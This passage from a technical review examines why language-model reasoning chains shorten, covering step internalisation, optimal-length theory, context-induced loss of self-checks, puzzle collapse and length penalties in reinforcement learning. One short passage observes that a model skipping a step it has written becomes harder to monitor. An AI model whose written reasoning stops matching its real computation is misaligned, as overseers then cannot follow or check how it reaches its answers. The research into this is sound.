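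The variety of training examples also mattered. Training once on 384,000 examples takes the same compute as training 64 times on 6,000, but both compressed forms benefited more from the larger set than the explicit form did. Repeating the small set still improved models trained on composed solutions. It made those trained on implicit solutions worse, perhaps because these models memorised answers instead of learning the hidden operations.

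Models trained only on pairs also had trouble when a problem had an odd number of operations, such as 25. This left one operation over, and the models had never seen a single operation written by itself. Their accuracy was close to chance, which was one in 23. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers then taught them to handle the leftover operation. Their responses lengthened sharply when the reward began to rise and shortened again later. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the models first split the pairs into single operations, then went back to pairs for most of the work.

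*When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that models trained on compressed reasoning chains stayed within 90% of their original accuracy over a wide range of compression, after which accuracy dropped abruptly. Compression hurt performance more on mathematics than on general questions, but using a teacher model that wrote long chains allowed more compression before the drop.

### Moving the steps inside the model

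Gradual internalisation goes further: training starts with full chains and removes more and more of the text, so that the model has to carry out the missing steps internally. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), a model trained this way reached 99% accuracy on multiplying two nine-digit numbers. On grade-school word problems, accuracy was between 30% and 51%, depending on the model.

The method is harder to apply to longer chains. *CODI* (2025) reports that the method "almost fails" on grade-school mathematics when the solutions are written in full sentences, even though they average only about 62 tokens. In *When Internalization Fails*, Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tried a similar curriculum on competition mathematics, training Qwen2.5-7B on chains from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They found little benefit and link this to the length and variety of the chains.

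Heddaya and colleagues also found that when they cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens, models trained in the ordinary way wrote more text afterwards. Anyone counting only the reasoning tokens would have recorded a shortcut, although the models may have moved the work into their answers. Of the shortened training texts compared in the study, the best was the explanation that the teacher model writes after it finishes reasoning.

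Models that internalise steps may also fail on unfamiliar problems. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports poor performance outside the training distribution, whereas Liu and colleagues' models mostly improved on harder problems. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues kept complete solutions in the training data, so their models could still write the steps out.

### Why the best length depends on ability and difficulty

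If a model can do more in each step, it needs fewer of them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, turn this idea into a formula. Let T be the number of operations in the problem, N the number of written steps and M the largest number of operations the model can handle in one step. Each step carries two risks. The model may set up the wrong subproblem, with probability T/C, where C is the greatest difficulty it has learned to deal with. It may also get the subproblem wrong, with probability T/(NM). Leaving out a constant factor, the chance that every step is right is:

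A(N) = [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(NM))]ᴺ

More steps make each subproblem easier but add opportunities for error. Take a problem with 12 operations and a 5% chance of setting up each step wrongly. The formula gives these accuracies for two imaginary models:

| Written steps | Weaker model (M = 10) | Stronger model (M = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 38% |
| 2 | 14% | 44% |
| 5 | 20% | 41% |
| 12 | 15% | 29% |

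The weaker model does best with about five steps and the stronger one with about two. Under these assumptions, doubling M halves the best number of steps, apart from rounding, and harder problems need more steps.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models on difficult competition problems. They collected 60 solutions of varied length to each question. The best length, meaning the one with the highest accuracy, fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. For the smallest model, the best length also rose with question difficulty (r = 0.57). The comparison of model sizes used only 30 questions per model, and it counted steps, so a larger model might have written fewer but longer ones.

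Other work supports this. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) found that larger models within the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families settled on shorter chains, and that different reinforcement learning algorithms led to similar lengths. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found a length at which accuracy peaks across a range of models and reasoning tasks. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives the effect of ability from a different theory and criticizes Wu and colleagues' model for depending on specific assumptions about how errors grow with difficulty. Its own tests found no clear best length for the hardest group of competition problems.

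If a model's reasoning chains are longer than the most accurate length, rewarding correct answers should be enough to shorten them. Wu and colleagues proved this for a simplified case and tested it on a small model that had learned to solve 24-operation problems in 5, 6, 8, 12 or 24 steps. During reinforcement learning, the model came to prefer 5 steps, which gave 96% accuracy, compared with 68% for 24 steps. Because 5 was also the shortest option, the experiment doesn't show whether the model preferred the most accurate length or the shortest. The theory also allows chains to grow, so it is compatible with R1-Zero's chains growing under a reward that also ignored length.

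Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as further ways of dividing up a problem. But a check repeats work to catch an error, and in their formula an extra step can only introduce one. The argument therefore better explains why a capable model might merge intermediate steps than why it would stop checking its answers.

### How far the results carry over to large models

None of these training sets was designed to teach refusal or the safe handling of harmful requests. A model can therefore learn to leave out or bypass steps without safety training, and a missing step is not in itself evidence that safety training interfered. A length penalty is not necessary either. Wang and colleagues' chains had a fixed length, and the reinforcement learning in Wu and colleagues' small model rewarded only correct answers. Liu and colleagues favoured brevity, but by selecting short correct solutions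 as training examples. In all three studies, accuracy held steady or rose on the problems the models had trained on. Even so, a model can become harder to monitor when it bypasses a step it has written.

It is much less certain that the same mechanisms explain short chains in large reasoning models. The small tasks have a known sequence of operations, while real problems can involve searching, abandoning an approach and checking the result. The proof in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) concerns parity, the question of whether a count is odd or even, in a network where only one component is trained. It depends on dividing parity into stages that training can remove in turn, and ordinary reasoning has no such obvious division.

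The incentive is also hard to identify in large models. Wang and colleagues knew exactly how often the problem and the written step were wrong, and the difference between those error rates determined whether their models bypassed the step. Nobody has comparable figures for the text that large models learn from. The experiments also left out reinforcement learning, which shapes most current reasoning models. Researchers could apply INR to an openly available large model by editing an intermediate value in its chain. They would need problems in which the edit should change the answer, and they would have to account for the model correcting the altered value.

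## Experiments that add context or difficulty

Outsiders rarely know all of a large reasoning model's training data, but they can control its prompt. If the model writes less on the same problem when the surrounding text changes, the surrounding text caused the shortening. Rodionov and colleagues ran this experiment on five models and then identified which part of the reasoning chain was missing.

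### The same problem in four settings

In the baseline setting, the prompt contained only the problem and a standard instruction. In the long-input setting, 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, came before the problem. In the multi-turn setting, the model had already worked on an unrelated problem in the same conversation. In the subtask setting, the prompt contained two unrelated problems, and the researchers halved the token count to get a figure for each problem.

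The experiments used 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems from IMOAnswerBench and 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Models could write up to 80,000 reasoning tokens, a limit that almost never cut off their reasoning. The baseline column gives each model's accuracy and average number of reasoning tokens. The other columns give the change from that baseline, in percentage points for accuracy and in percent for tokens.

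| Benchmark | Model | Baseline | Subtask | Long input | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% / 28,771 | −12.1 / −30% | −6.7 / −43% | −7.5 / −40% |
| Olympiad | Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% / 9,240 | −19.9 / −39% | −5.7 / −32% | −1.7 / −19% |
| Olympiad | gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% / 24,180 | −9.8 / −28% | −9.8 / −51% | −4.5 / −18% |
| Olympiad | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% / 23,090 | −15.8 / −41% | −2.5 / −14% | −0.3 / −6% |
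| Olympiad | Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% / 29,615 | −9.8 / −34% | −4.0 / −21% | −2.0 / +3% |
| Science | Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% / 12,364 | −1.5 / −41% | −3.0 / −44% | −1.3 / −62% |
| Science | Gemma 4 31B | 84.1% / 3,638 | −4.3 / −39% | −1.5 / −44% | −5.6 / −63% |
| Science | gpt-oss-120b | 78.3% / 10,762 | −14.3 / −31% | −20.7 / −66% | −5.8 / −58% |
| Science | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.6% / 12,927 | −0.2 / −39% | 0.0 / −16% | −0.9 / −74% |
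| Science | Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6% / 11,121 | −10.9 / −31% | −3.6 / −31% | −8.4 / −58% |

Reasoning chains were shorter than the baseline in 29 of the 30 comparisons. The exception was Kimi K2 Thinking, which wrote slightly more on olympiad problems that followed an unrelated problem.

Accuracy did not fall in proportion to the amount of text cut. On the science questions, Gemini wrote 74% less in the multi-turn setting (3,334 tokens, down from 12,927) and gave about two fewer correct answers. With long input, gpt-oss-120b wrote 66% less (3,711 tokens, down from 10,762) and gave about 41 fewer correct answers.

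Those two cases differ in both model and context, but the same thing happens within gpt-oss-120b's results. It scored 72.5% with 4,476 tokens in the multi-turn setting and 64.0% with 7,466 tokens in the subtask setting. Chain length alone cannot explain the lower score, so the added material must also have affected how the model used the tokens it wrote.

Difficulty explains some of the variation. Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 olympiad problems 50 times each with Gemma and gpt-oss-120b, and found that long input hurt performance mostly on the medium and hard problems. Gemini answered nearly 90% of the science questions correctly at baseline, so much of the text it dropped may have been unnecessary.

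The subject of the added text seems to matter little. When the researchers replaced Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-27B shortened their reasoning on olympiad problems slightly more than before and lost about as much accuracy. The shortening grows with the amount of added text. On MATH-500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, a few hundred irrelevant tokens cut Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning chains by 18%, and longer insertions cut them by half.

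Reasoning chains also shortened on programming tasks. In the multi-turn setting, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 6,222 tokens instead of 22,837, and its accuracy fell from 87% to 81%. When gpt-oss-120b had two programming tasks in one prompt, it solved 51% of those in one position and 86% of those in the other, compared with 89% when tasks were given alone. It is odd that the loss was almost entirely in one position, and it could come from the response format or code extraction rather than weaker reasoning.

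### Where the missing text was

Rodionov and colleagues located the first candidate answer in each chain on MATH-500 to find out which part of the chain had shrunk. The table compares baseline with long input, and its last column is the total length minus the position of the first candidate answer.

| Model | Tokens up to the first candidate answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 797 → 698 (−12%) | 2,624 → 1,677 (−36%) |
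| Qwen3.5-27B | 574 → 516 (−10%) | 4,115 → 2,029 (−51%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 656 → 638 (−3%) | 1,273 → 589 (−54%) |

In all three models, at least 90% of the missing tokens came after the first candidate answer. After stating a final answer, Qwen3-32B ended its chain 68% of the time with long input and 57% without it.

These figures come from problems the models usually solve. On an olympiad problem, the first candidate answer is more likely to be wrong, and the text after it may contain a new attempt as well as a check. The loss of accuracy on hard problems could therefore come from giving up the search for a solution as much as from skipping checks.

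### Continuing the same chain in a different context

A chain might end early because of the prompt or because of something already written in the chain. To separate these causes, Rodionov and colleagues took chains that Qwen3-32B had written with long input, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. They varied only the amount of irrelevant text in the prompt.

| Irrelevant text in the prompt | Chain ends | Contains "wait" | Contains "but" | Contains "maybe" |
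|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 46% | 23% |
| 128 tokens | 26% | 10% | 38% | 17% |
| 16,000 tokens | 46% | 5% | 20% | 9% |

In one example, the model had to count the divisors of 196 and found the answer, 9, by two methods. It then checked the answer again when given no irrelevant text, but wrote its final answer without another check when given 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text.

Because the chain up to that point was identical, the context must have caused the difference. This is the best evidence in the study that irrelevant text suppresses self-checks. The evidence is less clear for other models. With no added text, Gemma ended 35.0% of its baseline chains. With long input it ended 35.5%, although long input had shortened its complete chains by 36%. An earlier exchange raised the figure to 56.8%. Long input may affect Gemma earlier in the chain than the last 64 tokens.

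The researchers also interrupted Qwen3-32B's chains at the same point and asked the model to rate its partial solution. For chains written with long input, it chose the highest rating, "almost certain", 41% of the time when they removed the irrelevant text and 85% when the prompt contained 16,000 tokens of it. When they interrupted the chains halfway, the figures were 17% and 37%.

Higher stated confidence is consistent with stopping sooner, but the same change may cause both, rather than the confidence causing the model to stop. The size of the effect also depends on the question. On a scale from 0 to 99, the share of top ratings rose only from 82% to 90%.

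### Attempts to restore the missing checks

If dropped checks cause the errors, making the model check again should correct them. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning chains for olympiad problems, written with long input, and added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again." They had the model continue each chain once with the Shakespeare text still in the prompt and once without it.

| Model | Long input | Extra check, text kept | Extra check, text removed | Baseline |
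|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8% | 68.5% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

Gemma recovered most of its lost accuracy, but only when the irrelevant text was removed. The text therefore seems to make checks less effective as well as less frequent. Qwen3.5-27B recovered 1.5 points (about six of 400 problems) of the 6.7 it had lost. The rest of its loss probably has another cause, such as approaches it never tried.

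Asking for more effort did not undo the shortening. A prompt demanding "absolute maximum" effort and a written record of every step raised gpt-oss-120b's output with long input from 11,876 to 13,494 tokens. But it also raised the baseline from 24,180 to 27,525 tokens, so long input still shortened the model's reasoning chains by 51%.

With long input, the prompt raised Gemma's accuracy from 67.0% to 70.9% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 67.8% to 70.5%, even though Qwen wrote slightly fewer tokens than before. gpt-oss-120b wrote more, but it was the only model whose accuracy fell, from 64.0% to 61.8%. Chain length was therefore a poor measure of whether the prompt helped.

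Fine-tuning had the opposite result, restoring the length but not all the accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues further trained a version of Olmo 3, an openly available model family from the Allen Institute for AI, on a tenth of its original reasoning examples. They left about a quarter of these examples unchanged and put irrelevant text or conversation before the rest. The table shows results on MATH-500.

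| Added context | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% / 2,671 | 96.1% / 2,869 |
| Conversation, 16,000 tokens | 92.2% / 1,781 | 94.5% / 2,674 |
| Conversation, 32,000 tokens | 89.1% / 1,611 | 89.8% / 2,606 |
| Shakespeare, 32,000 tokens | 91.4% / 1,908 | 93.8% / 2,806 |

Before fine-tuning, the longer conversation shortened chains by 40% and lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. After fine-tuning, it shortened them by only 9%, but accuracy was still 6.3 points below the new baseline. In this setting, shorter chains therefore cannot have been the main reason for the wrong answers.

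### The Olmo 3 checkpoints

The Allen Institute has published several checkpoints of Olmo 3 (copies of the model saved at different stages of training), so Rodionov and colleagues could look for the stage at which the shortening appears. The Think model went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning examples, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and then reinforcement learning. The Instruct model is a separate variant that answers without a reasoning chain, so its token counts are for the response.

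| Olmo 3 7B model | Baseline | Subtask | Long input | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 91.2% / 925 | 89.1% / 1,139 | 89.8% / 1,162 | 90.5% / 1,089 |
| Think, after SFT | 94.5% / 2,671 | 90.2% / 1,829 | 91.4% / 1,908 | 89.1% / 1,611 |
| Think, after DPO | 93.5% / 3,051 | 89.7% / 2,286 | 91.0% / 2,437 | 88.7% / 2,395 |
| Think, final | 95.2% / 3,664 | 92.1% / 2,851 | 93.2% / 2,859 | 92.2% / 2,788 |

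After SFT, the added context already shortens Olmo 3's chains by 29% to 40%. The reduction is 20% to 25% after DPO and 22% to 24% in the final model. Olmo 3 therefore did not need preference training or reinforcement learning to develop this behaviour, and neither stage made it worse in relative terms.

This is evidence against later training causing context-dependent shortening in Olmo 3, but it does not rule out such an effect in other models. The comparison covers one small model on one mathematics benchmark, and another developer's preference data or length penalty could have a different effect. It also does not rule out safety training as a cause, because the SFT data may have included examples of safe responses, and the comparison could not separate their effect from that of the reasoning examples. Separating the two would require checkpoints that differ only in safety training.

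The Instruct model wrote 18% to 26% more with added context. The shortening might therefore come from learning to write long chains, though the two variants also differ in other ways. In Qwen3.5-27B, long input shortened responses by 53% with reasoning on and by 19% with it off, so reasoning mode seems to amplify the effect in that model rather than create it.

One plausible explanation is that models learn to check their work from examples with clean prompts, and the habit weakens when the prompt looks different. Fine-tuning on examples with cluttered prompts restored most of the reasoning length, which supports this explanation. Rodionov and colleagues leave open whether models also have a more general difficulty with long inputs, and they have not traced the effect inside a model. Their prompts are deliberately artificial, so the results cannot explain why a deployed agent ends a long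 task early.

### Shorter chains on puzzles that are too hard

Making the problem harder can also shorten the chain. The best-known evidence comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a mid-2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, on four puzzles whose size they could adjust.

Tower of Hanoi is the easiest of the puzzles to analyse. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the minimum number of moves:

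M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

As the puzzles grew, the models first wrote longer chains while their accuracy declined. The chains began to shrink near the puzzle size at which accuracy reached zero, although most were well below the 64,000-token limit. The shortening was sharpest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Giving the models a correct algorithm for Tower of Hanoi did not help, so they had trouble carrying out a method as well as finding one.

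Rodionov and colleagues' models could usually solve the problem and wrote less when something irrelevant came with it, whereas the models in Apple's study wrote less as they approached puzzles they could not solve at all. If the short chains in Apple's study were shortcuts, they were the kind a model takes when it cannot carry out the steps.

Critics objected that the output limit could have caused the failures. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, after correcting an earlier figure of 5. At that rate, a solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so no model could have written out the larger solutions. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

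The limit does not explain the earlier failures. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, but a solution for eight needs only about 2,550 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. The prompt told models to write out the complete list of moves for every solution they explored, and with ten disks only six lists would fit. However, a model that ran out of room would leave a chain close to the limit, not a short one. A learned tendency to abbreviate very long lists could still have shortened the chains, and token counts cannot distinguish that from an inability to continue.

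A long solution also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 31 moves about 73% of the time but 255 moves only about 8% of the time. Accuracy can therefore collapse without a sudden change in how the model reasons. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 with random sampling turned off, and it still collapsed. This rules out unlucky token sampling as the cause, but a model can make systematic errors without randomness.

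A more damaging objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a boat and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot all get across, so the larger puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues also dropped these puzzles. They point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves.

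The number of pairs is a poor guide to difficulty in River Crossing, because with a boat that holds four, one pair can stay aboard and bring the others over one pair at a time. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, reports that models solved some puzzles with more than 100 pairs but that certain intermediate ones were nearly impossible for them. It also reports that token use dropped sharply on tasks the models could not solve. It attributes the drop to the models perceiving that they could not solve those tasks, but this explanation is a guess.

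Newer models can scale their reasoning on some tasks. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved problems such as finding the majority value in a list with near-perfect accuracy, and its reasoning tokens increased in proportion to problem size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest majority problems and answered about 75% of them correctly. These tasks differ from Apple's puzzles, and the tests never reached a size at which GPT-5.2 failed. The results show that the old thresholds should not be applied to newer models, but not whether a newer model's reasoning would get shorter near its own limit.

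### When added context or difficulty makes chains longer

Irrelevant text does not always shorten reasoning. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distractors to questions from 11 datasets. Some were random documents or chat histories, and others were "hard negatives", passages that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. As distractors became more similar to the question, models wrote more reasoning tokens and gave fewer correct answers.

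Lee and colleagues suggest that models mistake a similar passage for useful information and use tokens examining it. They also found that one small model gave the distractors more attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, when its answer was incorrect than when it was correct. In Rodionov and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the chains contained a brief dismissal of the Shakespeare text and then moved on.

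The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. Lee and colleagues found that longer distractors were weakly correlated with shorter outputs, which matches the direction of Rodionov and colleagues' result. Lee and colleagues also measured the increase in reasoning from the least to the most similar distractors, not from a prompt without a distractor. Unrelated text could therefore shorten a chain of reasoning while a misleading passage lengthens it again. The mathematical lemmas in Rodionov and colleagues' test were on the right subject but not written to resemble each question, which may be why their effect was similar to that of the Shakespeare text.

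However, confidence moved in opposite directions. With more hard negatives, the models spread their probability more evenly over possible next tokens, a sign of greater uncertainty. With irrelevant text, Qwen3-32B rated its partial solutions more highly. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the measures differ, but it is hard to explain both with a single mechanism.

Lee and colleagues' headline figure, a performance drop of up to 80%, comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest model they tested. It is based on a harmonic mean, which gives very low scores a lot of weight. Most of the drop comes from one tool-use task, where the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls by about 45%, which is still a large loss. Every model they tested lost accuracy on average with each kind of distractor.

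Harder questions can also lengthen reasoning chains. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on what characters in a story believe about one another's beliefs. As the questions added layers of belief, DeepSeek-R1 became more likely to write long, wrong responses. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest.

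Gong and colleagues conclude that prolonged reasoning is harmful on such tasks, but an output limit may have caused some of the errors. They capped output at 2,048 tokens (roughly 8,000 characters of English) wherever they could adjust the limit, and DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. Some of those responses may have reached the limit before giving an answer. The limit would not explain why harder questions led to longer responses, so that finding is more secure.

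The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a broader mismatch that fits both patterns, in which models tend to write too much on simple problems and reason too little on complex ones. The length of the chain on a hard problem may depend on how far the problem lies beyond the model's ability. In Apple's puzzles, chains grew with difficulty as long as the model still had some chance of success.

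### Whether "overload" is one effect

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, compare several kinds of load directly. They borrow a distinction from educational psychology between intrinsic load, which comes from the task, and extraneous load, which comes from its presentation. Their benchmark, CogLoadBench, keeps a problem fixed and changes its presentation in one of five ways. They ask for a short answer with a brief explanation and measure only accuracy, so the results cannot show whether load shortens a model's chain of reasoning.

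The changes had very different effects on five open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Mixing the statements of several mathematics problems together lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 55.1%. Asking the models to remember three words made no difference on mathematics. Making distractors more similar to the target lowered accuracy on analogies from 52.3% to 21.0%. However, it raised accuracy from 93.8% to 97.8% on problems that involved following a sequence of changes, where the names in the question already identified the right sequence.

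Gupta and colleagues also trained a small classifier to tell harder presentations of a problem from easier ones, using each model's internal activity as it read the prompt. They measured how often the classifier ranked the harder presentation higher, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.93 when the training data included all five kinds of load, but fell to 0.65 when they left one kind out and tested the classifier on it. Results were close to chance for similar distractors, secondary tasks and indirect references, so these kinds of load do not share one simple pattern of internal activity.

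Harder mathematics problems lowered accuracy by 16.9 points and harder analogies lowered it by 56.6, but the classifier's score barely changed. Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence that the score measures presentation and not difficulty. It is weaker evidence that presentation and difficulty affect a model in unrelated ways, because the researchers trained the classifier only on differences in presentation. The classifier may simply have learned to recognise a crowded or shuffled prompt.

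"Overload" is therefore useful as a general term for several effects, but it is too broad to explain any particular short chain. Unrelated text, misleading text and excessive difficulty can all lower accuracy, but they change the chain in different ways. An explanation based on overload needs to specify the kind, because each leads to a different prediction. If unrelated text shortened the chain, removing that text should lengthen it. If the problem is too hard for the model, a smaller version of the problem should produce a longer chain, as it did near the point of collapse in Apple's puzzles. Misleading text is a less likely cause of a short chain, because models tend to write more when the added text more closely resembles the question.

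## Training runs in which reasoning shrinks or collapses

Removing irrelevant text from a prompt can restore some of the missing reasoning, but training changes the model itself, so its chains may stay short on every prompt. Developers often want shorter chains, because long ones are slow and expensive to generate. However, token counts can fall in the same way at first whether training is trimming repetition or ruining the model's reasoning, so developers need other measurements to tell the two apart.

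### How a length penalty can punish a correct answer

Most of the runs below use group-based reinforcement learning, the method that produced R1-Zero. Each answer's training signal is how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's mean.

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, examine what happens when the score includes a simple length penalty:

- correct answer: reward = 1 − γ × length
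- wrong answer: reward = 0

Length is the number of tokens, and γ is a small number that the developer chooses. Suppose γ is 0.0001 and the model writes two correct answers, of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and two wrong ones. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.33.

| Answer | Reward | Difference from the mean | Training signal | Signal without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
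| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.8 | +0.55 | +1.68 | +1 |
| Correct, 8,000 tokens | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.15 | +1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.76 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.76 | −1 |

Training would make both correct answers more likely without the penalty, but the penalty makes the long one less likely, even though half the answers in the group are wrong.

The wrong answers contribute to this. If p is the share of correct answers, the difference from the mean for a correct answer is:

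(1 − p) − γ × (length − p × average length of correct answers)

In the example, p is 0.5 and the correct answers average 5,000 tokens, so the formula compares the long answer with 2,500 tokens. If it used the full 5,000, the long answer would come out at +0.2. Peng and colleagues call this the dilution of the length baseline. It moves both correct answers down by 0.25 and the wrong answers up by 0.25, so the penalty weakens the training signal for correctness. The gap between the two correct answers stays at 0.6.

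### Easy and hard problems under the same penalty

A fixed γ also applies the same penalty per token no matter how much reasoning a problem needs, which Peng and colleagues call the difficulty-penalty mismatch. With this γ, a correct answer longer than 10,000 tokens earns less than a wrong answer. If a hard problem takes 12,000 tokens, for example, a correct answer earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. On an easy problem, correct answers of 400 and 800 tokens earn 0.96 and 0.92, and Peng and colleagues argue that such a small difference hardly discourages repetition.

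The paper's experiments support the claim about hard problems. Its method weakens the length term when few answers in the group are correct. Removing that adjustment lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME contest from 26.5% to 21.9%, although it shortened the chains by only 6%. Accuracy on the easier MATH-500 problems barely changed.

Peng and colleagues' results fit the claim about easy problems less well. The table gives accuracy and average token count for two small models before training, after training with a plain length penalty, and after training with their method.

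| Model | Training | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | None | 81.2% / 1,683 | 21.9% / 12,158 |
| | Plain penalty | 76.1% / 421 | 23.3% / 10,160 |
| | Peng and colleagues | 85.0% / 1,211 | 26.5% / 9,616 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | None | 86.9% / 1,700 | 31.1% / 8,301 |
| | Plain penalty | 77.2% / 224 | 27.5% / 6,437 |
| | Peng and colleagues | 86.9% / 672 | 29.8% / 6,109 |

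The plain penalty shortened the grade-school chains by 75% and 87% but the AIME chains by only 16% and 22%. It was too strong for the grade-school problems, where it also did the most damage.

Dividing by the standard deviation probably explains this. Suppose all four answers to an easy problem are correct, two with 400 tokens and two with 800. Their rewards then differ only because of length, with 0.96 for the shorter answers and 0.92 for the longer ones. The standard deviation is 0.02, so the signals are +1 and −1, as strong as those for right and wrong answers in the earlier example without a penalty. Because γ cancels out in the division, even a tiny penalty produces signals this strong when every answer is correct.

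Peng and colleagues' method compares the length of a correct answer only with the lengths of other correct answers. For the four answers in the first example, with a penalty weight of 0.3, it would give the short correct answer about +0.7 and the long one about +0.6, so training would favour both. The researchers acknowledge that too large a weight could still lead a model to skip necessary checks on very hard problems.

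### Shortening that preserves ability

A developer can also reward brevity without ranking a correct answer below a wrong one. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces LASER, a method that gives a correct answer 1 and a wrong one −0.5. A correct answer within a target length gets an extra 0.5. With a target of 4,096 tokens, the four answers from the first example would score 1.5, 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The mean is 0.375, so the 8,000-token answer, which scores 1, is still well above the mean.

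A variant called LASER-D sets separate length targets for easy, medium and hard problems and updates them during training. Each target is the shortest length at which the model can still be expected to produce at least one complete, correct answer in a group. The table compares these methods with a hard cutoff, which stops each answer at a fixed length during training and treats unfinished answers as wrong. The starting model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B.

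| Training | AIME 2024 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% / 15,956 | 56.9% / 10,177 |
| Cutoff at 4,096 tokens | 19.2% / 2,481 | 49.4% / 1,646 |
| Cutoff at 8,192 tokens | 24.8% / 4,465 | 55.3% / 2,915 |
| LASER, target 2,048 | 29.2% / 4,815 | 57.1% / 2,895 |
| LASER-D, target 4,096 | 34.2% / 5,750 | 60.3% / 3,520 |

The 8,192-token cutoff and LASER with a target of 2,048 produced answers of almost the same average length, but only the cutoff lowered accuracy. More than three quarters of the original model's AIME answers exceeded 8,192 tokens, so many long solutions that might have ended correctly were cut off and marked wrong. LASER-D raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model by about two points while cutting its tokens by 60%. A related variant cut a 32-billion-parameter model's tokens by 38% but lowered accuracy by about one point.

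Liu, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini label the behaviours in the chains that one of these models wrote for AIME 2024, to find out what had disappeared. Backtracking, in which a model abandons an approach and tries another, fell from over 30% of labelled behaviours to just above 10%. The shares of verification, case enumeration and subgoal setting stayed about the same. Words such as "wait" and "recheck" also became rarer per token, then more common again later in training while the answers remained short.

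Accuracy also held up, which makes this the best-documented case of healthy shortening. It is weaker evidence that the model kept its self-checks, because the figures are shares of all behaviours rather than counts, and the model's AIME chains had shrunk to about a third of their original length. Unless the labelled behaviours became much more densely packed, a stable share of verification means far fewer checks per problem. The model evidently did not need the dropped checks on these benchmarks, but it might need them on others.

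### When outputs collapse

*Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways such training can fail. In what the paper calls length collapse, the token count drops sharply while the reward keeps rising, whereas in training collapse both drop. Length also falls and reward also rises in successful runs, so only a loss of ability distinguishes a length collapse from them.

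Their clearest case is Llama 3.1 8B. They first fine-tuned it on worked solutions and then used reinforcement learning with different rewards.

| Reward | MATH-500 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 28.8% / 599 | 15.9% / 697 |
| Correctness plus a cosine length reward | 10.0% / 11 | 9.5% / 9 |
| Correctness plus the length reward from Kimi k1.5 | 21.4% / 97 | 13.3% / 98 |
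| Correctness with a conciseness score | 29.6% / 340 | 16.4% / 425 |

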